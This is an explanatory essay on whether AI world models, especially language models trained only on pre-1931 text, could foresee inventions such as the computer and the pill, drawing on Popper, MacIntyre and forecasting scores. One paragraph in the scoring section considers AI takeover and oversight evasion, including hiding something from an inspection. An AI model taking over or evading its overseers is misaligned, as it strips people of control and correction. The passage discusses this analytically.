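# Can AI world models anticipate unprecedented inventions and cultural change?

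## What it means to anticipate something unprecedented

Forecasters mostly work from precedent. An insurer prices next year's fire risk from the fires of past decades, and a weather service learns from past weather. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from data do the same on a far larger scale, using regularities in records of past events to predict what comes next. Inventions, revolts and changes of moral opinion are harder to predict because the record contains nothing quite like them until they arrive. A well-read forecaster in 1930, for example, would have had to anticipate the computer, the contraceptive pill or the American civil rights movement without a close precedent.

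Some people of the time tried something similar. In September 1931 the New York Times asked eight eminent men to describe the world of 2011. *Views of 2011 From 1931*, a post on the law firm blog Abnormal Use, reprints long extracts. The sociologist William Ogburn was as well placed as anyone to answer. According to PBS, he ran the research for *Recent Social Trends*, a 1,700-page statistical portrait of the country commissioned by President Hoover. Ogburn expected automatic factories, fewer farmers, more divorce, and women spending more of their lives outside the home. He also expected poverty to vanish and the population to level off at 160 million, about half of what it became. He named the electron tube as humanity's most versatile servant but did not foresee the electronic computer, though the first ones ran on such tubes.

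On the pill, the clues were remarkably good. The Innsbruck physiologist Ludwig Haberlandt had made a female animal temporarily infertile by 1921, by transplanting ovaries from a pregnant one. In September 1930 he told a congress in Vienna that a hormonal preparation, Infecundin, would soon be ready for clinical experiments, and he repeated this in *Die hormonale Sterilisierung des weiblichen Organismus* (1931). (Edda Haberlandt (2009), in *Ludwig Haberlandt*, dates the first trials to 1930, but his own words of 1931 still put them in the future.)

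The campaign for civil rights had left traces too. In March 1930 Hoover nominated to the Supreme Court a judge, John Parker, who had once campaigned to keep Black citizens from voting. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had its members threaten to vote against senators who backed him. The Senate rejected Parker by 41 to 39, and *NAACP lobbies against Judge John J. Parker's nomination to the Supreme Court* records that the association's Walter White took the credit. A year later the lawyer Nathan Margold wrote a report on legal strategy, which guided the association's court campaign against segregation, according to the Library of Congress' *NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund Records*.

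So a diligent reader could have found something, but would also have found many promising signs of things that never came. In hindsight, we pick out the clues that led somewhere. Infecundin was one of the signs that didn't, because the work stopped when Haberlandt died in 1932.

### How a system that predicts text comes to hold a world model

A world model is what a system has learned about how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict what happens next or what an action would cause. Engineers sometimes build one on purpose, for example by training a robot's software to predict the next camera image from the current image and a motor command. A language model gets there by a less direct route. Its training consists of guessing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, and each error leads to a small adjustment that makes the actual continuation more probable.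 Multiplying these guesses together gives a probability for a whole text:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

The formula does not refer to the world, but Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the texts are full of people's actions and their consequences. A model that has to continue a story about a bank closing its doors will guess better if it has learned how depositors behave. Learning to continue text can therefore teach a model both what people tend to do and what tends to follow. Zhu also cautions that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons, a limit that bears directly on unprecedented events.

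*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses "world model" in a stricter sense, to mean an internal representation of the world's state that a simple function can read off. In one of its examples, a network learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and a single artificial neuron in it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Accurate prediction alone does not show that a program has a world model in this sense. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and it would be odd to credit the table with a model of the game.

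A model can predict accurately without having learned the underlying laws, and this matters when the situation changes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted trajectories accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet, and its answers were wrong. The formulas that best fitted those answers bore no resemblance to Newton's law of gravity and differed from one slice of the data to another. Like Kepler's laws, the model described orbits well, but it had not learned Newton's laws, which also apply to other kinds of motion.

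Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that this limit is not inherent to the technology. They entered positions as continuous numbers instead of dividing each axis into 7,000 unrelated bins, added noise during training so that small errors did not compound, and let the network see only the last few positions. The network then computed forces, whereas with a longer history it had fitted ellipses. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which law they were looking for and could choose their assumptions to suit it. Any learner needs some assumption to go beyond its data, and for human affairs nobody has an equivalent of Newton's law to check the result against.

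### Four kinds of novelty

Statisticians call an event out of distribution when it is unlike those that produced a model's training data. Researchers can create this situation in a laboratory. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on cleanly spelled children's stories, then showed it typing errors, to be certain that the input was new to the model. The paper notes that it is hard to say what would count as truly out of distribution for models with very large training sets.

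Human history makes the difficulty worse because it has happened only once, and every event in it is new if described in enough detail. The crash of 1929, for example, had never happened before, but it was also one of many financial panics. It therefore helps to ask in what respect an event is new, and to distinguish four answers.

Some novelties are new combinations of known parts. Physiologists knew that pregnancy suspends ovulation and that the ovaries produce hormones, and Haberlandt combined these facts into the idea of hormonal contraception. Such combinations are hard to forecast because there are so many. A thousand known components yield about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. Nearly all of them are useless, and a forecaster has to guess which ones someone will make the effort to get working. The contraceptive pill also required a cheap hormone that worked when swallowed,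 which was not available in 1930.

Other novelties are familiar quantities that move outside their recorded range. Ogburn's population forecast concerned a number that every census since 1790 had reported, and it failed because that number reached levels never seen before. In such cases the forecaster at least knows what to measure. If the underlying relationships still hold at the new level, a model that has learned them can still predict the quantity, while one that has only fitted the past trend may not.

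A change in the rules is a harder problem. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how models age, distinguishes a shift in a model's inputs from "concept drift", in which the correct answer for the same input changes. Statisticians also call this a regime change. For example, in much of the American South in 1930, officials turned away most Black citizens who tried to register to vote. After the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the same application would usually succeed. A model with a perfect record of the 1930 pattern would have kept predicting refusals, and nothing on the application form would have indicated the change.

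Finally, some concepts don't have words yet. In 1930 a "computer" was a person who did calculations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* describes thousands of these clerks working in commerce, government and research, and a "computing machine" was a device that did a clerk's job. Our forecaster could have predicted faster machines of that sort. But a question about the market for software would have made no sense, because Alan Turing's account of a single machine that could carry out any calculation, given the right instructions, appeared only in 1936. The boundary is blurry, since Charles Babbage had designed a programmable engine a century earlier, but a forecaster can't give a probability to something it has no way to specify. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, put scientific breakthroughs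 and geopolitical shocks among the "unknown unknowns", possibilities that are hard even to list. A language model does give some tiny probability to every string of letters, including words not yet coined, but that hardly amounts to foresight.

Real events mix these kinds. The civil rights movement changed the rules partly by combining lawsuits, boycotts and church networks that already existed.

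### Five things one may anticipate

When people say that somebody "predicted" an invention, they may mean that the person expected something new to come, or that they knew what it would be, when it would come, who would adopt it, or what it would cause. The pill shows that a person can foresee some of these things and miss others.

Predicting that something would come was easy. The physicist Robert Millikan told the Times that the big changes of the next century would come from biology, a prediction that required no knowledge of biology. Haberlandt knew what the invention would be, but he was badly wrong about the timing. He expected clinical tests within a short while, but US regulators didn't approve an oral contraceptive until 23 June 1960, according to *Turning scientific serendipity into discoveries in breast cancer research and treatment*. The reception he got would have made adoption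 look doubtful, since colleagues accused him of hindering unborn life and his neighbours shunned his family. Yet within a few years of approval, millions of American women were taking the pill.

Forecasters can predict an effect correctly without predicting the invention that helped to bring it about. Ogburn foresaw that women's lives would become more like men's, but the printed extracts of his forecast don't mention the pill. Scientific American's *The Future Is Now* reports that Compton did much the same for communications, expecting print, speech and television to turn the earth into one great neighbourhood.

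A forecast's timing needs particular scrutiny. A forecast with no date can never be proved wrong, and for anyone who has to act on a forecast, an error of thirty years may be as bad as failing to predict the event at all.

### Keeping score

Checking forecasts requires probabilities and a rule for scoring them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Lu (2025) explains in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and that early language models often did worse because they favoured very high and very low numbers. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what occurred. In base 2 it is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

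| Probability given to an event that then happens | Surprisal (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.998 |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 0.999998 |

The choice of scoring rule matters for unprecedented events. The Brier score can never exceed 1, so it barely separates a forecaster who thought an event unlikely from one who thought it impossible. If a kind of event happens once in a hundred times, a forecaster who always says 1% will average 0.0099, and one who always says 0% will average 0.0100. Under surprisal, the first forecaster averages about 0.08 bits, while the second receives an infinite penalty when the event happens.

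Researchers can also compute surprisal directly from a language model's word probabilities. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) does this with a model trained only on text written before 1931. An event's surprisal then depends partly on how its description is worded.

Both rules require a question that somebody has already written down. Chandak and colleagues loosen this requirement a little by letting a model name its own answer, along with a probability q that the answer is right. A correct answer scores 1 − (q − 1)² and a wrong one −q², so an answer given at 30% scores 0.51 if right and −0.09 if wrong. This rule also gives a model its best average score when it reports the probability it actually believes. But someone still had to think of the question, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister.

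A single bad score is weak evidence that a forecaster made a mistake. An event given a 1% chance can happen even if the forecast was sound, and among a hundred independent events of that kind, the chance that at least one occurs is 63%. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, which is whether events given a 10% chance, for example, happen about 10% of the time. But a forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. Someone who gives the local frequency of rain as the forecast every morning is well calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

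Beneath this lies irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that no forecaster could remove with the information available, however able. If the best possible estimate from that information is p, a forecaster who says f will average a Brier score of

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

A skilled forecaster can reduce the first term to zero, but not the second. When p is 30%, nobody can average below 0.21, and for a fair coin the minimum is 0.25, or one bit per toss under logarithmic scoring. The minimum depends on what the forecaster knows. It was lower for someone who had heard Haberlandt speak in Vienna than for someone who had not, so an AI that reads everything may have a real advantage over people even if it reasons no better than they do. Chandak and colleagues write that there is a limit to how predictable social events are, but that nobody knows what it is. Some philosophers go further and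 hold that new knowledge is unpredictable in principle.

This matters for two scenarios that worry AI researchers: AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will, and oversight evasion, in which an AI avoids detection or correction by its overseers. An AI planning either would have to predict people, and in a takeover it would have to do so in circumstances that no record covers, partly because its own actions had created them. People under threat invent countermeasures, form unlikely alliances and change their minds. If much of this behavior is irreducibly hard to predict, greater intelligence alone would not make a long plan safe for the AI. But how much foresight the AI needs depends on the plan. Hiding something from next week's inspection may require only a good model of a familiar routine, and a system that can watch events and adjust may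 not need to predict the distant future. Overseers also face the problem of prediction, since they must anticipate methods of evasion that no AI has yet used.

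## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science born in Vienna, made the best-known case for thinking that new knowledge is unpredictable in principle. It stands in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Historicism was his name for the belief that social science can discover laws of history and use them to foretell what must come. He had Marxism chiefly in mind, which he had himself briefly embraced in 1919. As the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, Popper had the book's main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. The preface adds what he considered a refutation:

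1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper inferred from this that there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, the English economist who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

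Popper immediately qualified his conclusion by saying that economists can still make conditional forecasts, which predict that one thing will follow if another happens. His argument rules out predictions only to the extent that the outcome depends on knowledge people don't yet have. This limit is easy to miss. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, a blog post attacking a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future, opens by saying that Popper proved the future of humanity unpredictable, though it later quotes his narrower wording.

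Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought this was possible only because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, so astronomers can combine known laws with conditions that will persist. But society keeps changing, partly because of what its members learn.

### Why no predictor can foresee its own results

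Popper first supported the second premise with a very short argument. If knowledge grows at all, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1930 had known how to build an electronic computer, that knowledge would already have existed in 1930. Popper found this convincing but conceded that it was no proof. For a proof he referred to separate work, published in 1982 as *The Open Universe*. The proof was meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He credited the technique to Alan Turing, who had told him of it in about 1950.

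Popper's published attempts have had a mixed reception. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) examines three arguments from a paper he published in 1950. Two concern how hard it is for a machine to hold a complete description of itself, since the description would have to cover the act of describing. The third relies on Kurt Gödel's theorem that consistent formal systems of a certain strength contain questions they cannot settle. Popper suggested that a computer cannot foresee whether it will be able to answer such a question about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build the machine to return an error message whenever it meets a mathematical question, and anyone could predict that message.

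A simpler way to reach the result is to ask a computer, "Will your answer to this question be no?" Either answer is wrong, since "yes" predicts a "no" that the computer did not give, and "no" denies the one it just gave. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* turns this into a theorem that no physical computer is predictable to itself, because it cannot give the opposite of its prediction as its prediction. A faster computer would do no better. In *The Open Universe*, in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith accepted as reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty, although he disagreed sharply with Popper about free will.

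But the question is a trick question, and a machine that fails on it might still correctly answer every question anyone cares about. Popper extended the argument from single predictors to whole societies and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. The theorem guarantees that something will go unpredicted, but it gives no reason to think this will be an invention like the contraceptive pill rather than the answer to a riddle about computers.

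### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A forecaster in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim and the hub, then realizes that the prediction can no longer come true, because describing the wheel has already invented it.

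*Secular Stories Part 3*, in The North American Anglican, summarizes MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. One is radical conceptual innovation, his term for novelty that there are no words for yet. Another is that people cannot predict their own undecided actions. Someone who has yet to choose between two jobs can't forecast the choice without making it, and since other people's plans depend on such choices, groups become hard to predict as well. The third is that social life resembles a game in which the players have reasons to mislead one another. The last is accident, as when a head cold or a missed train changes the course of events.

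These sources of unpredictability do not all limit the same forecasters. A friend may foresee which job somebody will take. A card player's bluff fails against an opponent who can see the cards. Accident is the hardest to overcome, because if small causes can grow into large effects, any forecaster with imperfect measurements will fail.

MacIntyre argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social events lack, so they cannot be explained scientifically. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this conclusion, pointing out that it would leave no social science at all. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's argument but attributed the problem to self-interpretation. How people understand what they are doing is part of what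 makes it the event it is. When Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in 1960, for example, their action was a protest partly because they understood it as one. A forecaster without that idea might have predicted where everyone would sit but not that they would be protesting.

MacIntyre accepted modest predictions, since nobody could plan a life without them. But he thought that a wholly predictable society was impossible, and that governments which tried to create one would become rigid and inefficient, perhaps to the point of defeat. He added that this can take a long time, as the testimony from Auschwitz and the Gulag shows. Unpredictability may therefore help bring down a tyranny eventually, but not soon enough to help the people living under it.

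### Does new knowledge steer history?

A critic in Partisan Review (1959) thought Popper's first premise, which seems obvious, left out a step. The critic argued that scientific knowledge has influenced history only once people accepted it, and that they accepted it when it suited the needs and capabilities of their society. Those needs appear as observable tendencies, which the critic thought a forecaster could project.

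Haberlandt's career fits the first half of this objection well. He had the essential idea of the pill by 1921, and it changed almost nothing for decades. Yet the need for contraception was as real in 1930 as in 1960, so a forecaster who watched only needs could not have told the two dates apart. Knowledge also changes what a society needs and can do. The critic is right that acceptance matters, but a forecaster would then have to predict acceptance as well as future knowledge.

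The conclusion also follows less strictly from the premises than it appears to, because knowledge may strongly influence history without affecting every outcome. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* illustrates this with a prediction Popper often attacked. Even if nobody can foresee all the important developments, somebody might still be able to foresee that capitalism is doomed. The article doesn't accept that prediction and uses it only to show that people can know some future events while being ignorant of others.

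Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a similar objection using climate change. He argued that social and technological development are standard examples of what Popper calls unpredictable, and they affect the climate, but hardly anyone concludes that climate policy is pointless. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, which reports his comments, answers that climate science rests on physical laws, whereas forecasts of superintelligent AI rest on trends, and trends stop. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

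That answer is only half satisfying. The physics of greenhouse gases is lawlike, but the temperature in 2100 also depends on how much people emit, which depends in turn on power stations that no one has designed yet. Climate scientists therefore make conditional forecasts for several paths of emissions. Daniel's broader complaint was that Popper's proof may hold for a technical meaning of "predict" but not for the everyday meaning that matters in decisions. People making decisions need odds, and the argument so far does not show that odds are unobtainable.

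### Is the second premise true by definition?

A Mises Wire article raises a more basic objection to the second premise. Suppose a chemist in 1930 correctly describes something that scientists will accept in 1960. Popper can reply that the description was already knowledge in 1930, so the chemist did not predict future knowledge. But he could say this about any successful prediction. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has now, then by definition nobody has it now, however good people become at forecasting. The article compares this reasoning to that of a professor who tells students they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such question.

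Popper's claim is conditional, and the history of science satisfies the condition. The Mises Wire article also accepts that the next hundred years will probably bring many surprises. The objection still seriously weakens Popper's argument, because he offered a proof, while the expectation of more surprises rests on evidence about past ones. Logic alone cannot establish whether a good forecaster would be unable to predict most of tomorrow's knowledge or only a small part of it.

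### A predictor outside the society

The self-prediction theorem concerns a machine predicting its own output, and Popper extended it to a society predicting its own future knowledge. It doesn't follow that an outsider faces the same limit. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) remarks that Popper's notion of prediction may not be general enough because it places the predictor physically inside the world it predicts. Rummens and Cuypers argue that if the present fixes the future, an observer outside the universe who knew its laws and everything about its present state could predict its whole future, but a predictor inside it could not.

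An AI that models human society is inside the universe, but it need not be part of the society whose discoveries it is trying to predict. A present-day chemist watching the Vienna of 1930 through one-way glass would know that a hormone pill could prevent pregnancy, and Popper's argument would not stop her from expecting the Viennese to discover this. An AI much more capable than the people it watched would be in a similar position, except that it would have to work out the science that she remembers. MacIntyre's wheel example implies that such a system would have to invent something in order to predict it, which makes prediction harder but does not rule it out. AI systems can already make discoveries in one field, mathematics.

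This would not always be enough. Much knowledge comes from experiments, and no amount of reasoning from what had been published by 1930 could have guaranteed that a particular compound would work when swallowed. Even if a predictor invents something, people might instead invent an alternative that works just as well.

The outsider also loses its advantage if people learn what it predicts they will do. Rummens and Cuypers describe a predictor that must write down 0 or 1 at a fixed time to say how a voter will later choose in a referendum. Call the prediction P and the choice A. The prediction is correct if P = A. If the voter sees the prediction and always does the opposite, then A = not-P, so a correct prediction would require P = not-P, which is impossible. Even unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the voter's brain would not help. The argument does not depend on free will,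 because a simple computer program could replace the voter.

Everyone involved may know what will happen. If the predictor writes 0 whenever it finds no solution, the voter will choose 1, and the predictor can work this out too. But it can't write down the correct answer where the voter will see it.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that keeping a prediction secret may not prevent a person from defying it. A person who knows what data the predictor has, and can do the same calculation, can work out the prediction and act against it. This can fail if the person is wrong about which data the predictor has. A person who lacks the data can still pick at random among n options, which cuts the predictor's chance of success to 1/n. So a predictor's advantage over a determined opponent depends heavily on having information the opponent doesn't know about.

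Actions can also reveal a forecast. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to sell a policy. The driver understands what the agent expects, drives more carefully, and has no accident. McDonough finds the same pattern in the history of Marxism. Marx's published account of how capitalism would destroy itself gave capitalists a guide to preventing that outcome. An AI that acted on its predictions about people would likewise give them evidence of those predictions, and they could respond by doing something else.

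### What a forecaster can still say

Vaguer forecasts are possible even for Scriven's defiant chooser. If there are ten options, one can predict with some confidence that the person will not take the tenth. In Scriven's terms, confidence goes up as the information in the forecast goes down. The same holds for discoveries. Mises Wire notes that people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw what television would do without knowing how to make a set. Knowing what an invention will do is much less than knowing how it works, but it may be all that an investor or a censor needs.

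When the possible answers are known in advance, a forecaster can give each one a probability. Before a coin lands, the forecaster knows they will learn one of two facts and can put 50% on each. Some scientific questions have this form. In the 1840s, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each assumed that Newton's laws were correct and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the irregular motion of Uranus. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune, a discovery that scientists had predicted by scientific methods.

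A defender of Popper could answer that the calculation was the new knowledge and that Galle only confirmed it. If so, the premise excludes little that a forecaster would want to do. Neptune was predictable because astronomers already had the concepts of planet and position and lacked only the numbers. The argument is strongest where nobody can list the possible answers in advance, as with software in 1930.

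Popper's argument does not address when inventions will appear, though their dates depend on obstacles that nobody has met yet. Effects may be easier to foresee than inventions, as Ogburn's forecast about women's lives suggests, especially when several different inventions would produce the same effect.

### Discoveries made more than once

Ogburn had his own reasons for thinking that inventions can be foreseen. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), he and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both devised, and natural selection, which Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both proposed. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone designs with the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a culture has the necessary parts and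 enough capable people, somebody will put the parts together.

In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that it is normal for several scientists to make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once need explaining. He argued that many of these would have been repeated if a second scientist hadn't dropped the project after reading the first one's paper. Merton also observed that several people had independently come up with the theory of independent discovery.

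If two people independently reach the same result, it could be reached from what was publicly known. This counts against any reading of Popper on which discoveries come from nowhere, but it does not make a particular discovery inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed why in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, and compared the number of apples that more than one man would grab with Merton's counts of repeated discoveries.

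| Hands on the same apple, or independent discoverers | Apples expected by chance | Discoveries counted by Merton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | – |
| 1 | 368 | – |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The model fits well up to four. The surplus in the last two rows suggests that some apples are easier to reach than others, but chance alone produces most of the repeats, and more than a third of the apples are never picked. A forecaster could be sure that the men would pick many apples and that several men would grab the same one, but could not say which apples.

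The lists are imperfect evidence of foresight. Ogburn and Thomas counted the steamboat as one invention, although its various claimants built rather different boats, and a coarser description always makes more things look the same. They also compiled their list after the inventions had been made, and nobody in 1866 had published a prediction of when the telephone would arrive. The case of Bell and Gray shows that specialists already working on a problem may be close to an answer that others could reach too. This gives a well-informed observer perhaps a few years' warning, and in some cases only months.

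### The chance that the next thing is new

The apple picker's kind of forecast, that something will come without saying what, can be put into numbers. Turing devised a method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations)

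Suppose that a naturalist has caught 200 beetles, and that 30 species appear in the collection just once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next beetle belongs to a new species is 30/200, or 15%. The reasoning is that if the naturalist removes one beetle at random, the chance that its species is absent from the remaining 199 is exactly 30 in 200, because 30 of the beetles are the only members of their species in the collection. If the next beetle comes from the same woods by the same method, it should be new to the collection about as often. If the true chance is 15%, ten more beetles will include at least one new species about 80% of the time. The naturalist can make these estimates without knowing what a new beetle will look like.

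The method assumes that each observation is an independent draw from a source whose proportions stay fixed. Historical events often don't fit these assumptions. Patents reward inventors for avoiding what already exists, and rebels have good reason to copy tactics that worked nearby, so their choices aren't independent draws. Discoveries also change the chances of later ones, as when the transistor made possible devices that had been impractical before it. Such changes can make the estimate much too low.

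The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. A historian who sorted 200 revolts into "violent" and "peaceful" would probably find no kind that occurred only once, and would put the chance of novelty at zero. One who described each revolt in full would find 200 unique events and put the chance at 100%. Revolts have no broadly agreed classification comparable to beetle species. The estimate treats all new kinds equally, giving a new type of tin opener the same weight as nuclear fission. A historian can at least test a chosen set of categories by computing the estimate for successive past dates and checking how often the next event was new.

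Popper's argument shows that a society cannot already have the knowledge it has yet to gain, so a plan that treats present science as complete will probably go wrong at some point. The argument does not show how much a good forecaster could work out in advance, and it does not apply to an outsider that can make the discoveries first. It would take an experiment to find out whether a machine that knew only what people knew in 1930 could have arrived at the computer or the contraceptive pill.

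## Language models that know only the past, and tests of foreseeing discoveries

Researchers have begun to run experiments of this kind with vintage language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues released talkie, the largest such model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose that date because American copyright no longer covers works from 1930 or earlier.

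A language model trained only on text from before a past date is useful because we already know what happened next. We can check its forecast of 1957 immediately, but we will have to wait three decades to score a current model's forecast of 2057.

The simplest test is to ask such a model to describe the future. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model, talkie, described a 2026 with a billion people in Europe, iron railways across the continent, and steamships that took ten days from London to New York. The liner Bremen had crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929, so the steamship prediction was already out of date in 1930. A likely reason is that much of the training text is far older than 1930, and ordinary training gives recent text no special weight.

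When talkie was asked whether there would be a second world war, its answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." The answer also contained a warning about "smouldering animosities," with China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931. The forecast is hard to judge because it included no probability, and also because a chat model generates its words partly at random, so the same question might have produced a different answer on another try.

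### Surprise at events and surprise at words

Levine and colleagues also ran a test that uses probabilities directly. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the "On This Day" feature of the New York Times and computed talkie's surprisal for each one. They divided by length, so that long descriptions would not count for more:

surprisal per byte = −log₂ p(description) ÷ number of bytes

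A byte is roughly one letter. The idea came from Calcifer Computing, a group that had worked on what it calls temporal language models. The average surprisal per decade rose for events after the cutoff, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

One reading of this curve is that Talkie foresees events less well the further they are from 1930. Talkie's training text covers the statesmen and quarrels of 1930, which would help with the events of 1935 but much less with those of 1955. By 1970 only general knowledge would help, such as the fact that governments fall and ships sink. That kind of knowledge goes out of date slowly, which would explain the plateau.

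But the test measures more than foresight. If a description fits only one event, its surprisal has two parts:

−log₂ p(description) = −log₂ p(event) − log₂ p(wording | event)

The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. If a model gave such a launch a probability of one in a thousand, the event would add 10 bits of surprise. The model would still have to predict the letters of the name. Seven letters chosen at random from an alphabet of 26 add 33 bits, so one unfamiliar word can add more surprise than the event. (The word would add less for a model trained on some Russian text, since *sputnik* is an ordinary Russian word.) The decades after the war brought many new names for countries, agencies and machines, which would have pushed the curve up even if talkie had predicted every event.

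The jump at the cutoff is also partly due to memorization, because talkie's training data may include reports of the earlier events. The newspaper's list contains only events that happened, so we can't tell whether talkie gave them more probability than alternatives that didn't happen.

A cleaner test would compare the probabilities a model assigns to two headlines that use the same words but report different outcomes. In 1948 the Chicago Daily Tribune printed "Dewey Defeats Truman" about a presidential election that Truman had won. Comparing that headline with "Truman Defeats Dewey" would remove most of the effect of vocabulary.

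### Text from after the cutoff

A vintage model is informative only if its training data contains no later text. When the team asked talkie who was president in 1936, it produced Franklin Roosevelt's name and a list of several of his laws, some with the wrong dates. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the 13-billion-parameter version can also produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text gets in when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a later edition adds an introduction or footnotes. The team used a program to find documents with phrases that indicate a later date, but it missed some.

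Conventional scanning software makes so many errors in old print that a model trained on its output learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. Modern AI systems transcribe the pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which can contaminate a model meant to know only the past.

These leaks mostly concern the 1930s and 1940s, so they probably lower surprisal for those decades in the event test and make them look better foreseen than they were. Part of the delay before the steep rise in the 1950s may therefore be due to leaked knowledge. Answers that show no knowledge of later events don't prove that a model has none. Talkie contained details of the Second World War and still answered that no such war was coming.

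A series of models with different cutoffs would help. The Ranke-4B project has trained models with cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A researcher could give all five the same description of an event from 1950 and measure how its surprisal falls as the cutoff gets closer. Using the same description would cancel out much of the effect of wording, although the later models' training data would also contain more of the words.

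### Learning to program without having heard of computers

Talkie's makers also tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could write programs in Python, a modern programming language. This is the kind of novelty a forecaster has no words for. But the researchers introduced the new concept by showing the model a few example programs before each problem, so the test measures how fast the model can learn something new rather than whether it could have anticipated it.

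Each model had 100 attempts at a problem and passed if at least one was right, so a model that succeeded on only 1% of its attempts would pass more often than not. Even with this generous scoring, the vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web. The vintage models' correct answers were all either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to the examples.

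In the best of these small changes, the model was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write one that decodes it. It copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it had some grasp of inverse functions, which mathematicians knew about long before 1930. The vintage models' scores rose slowly with size, so a larger one would probably do better.

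### Could a model from 1911 have found general relativity?

As a harder test, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could rediscover general relativity. Einstein completed that theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915. Hassabis suggested the test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily.

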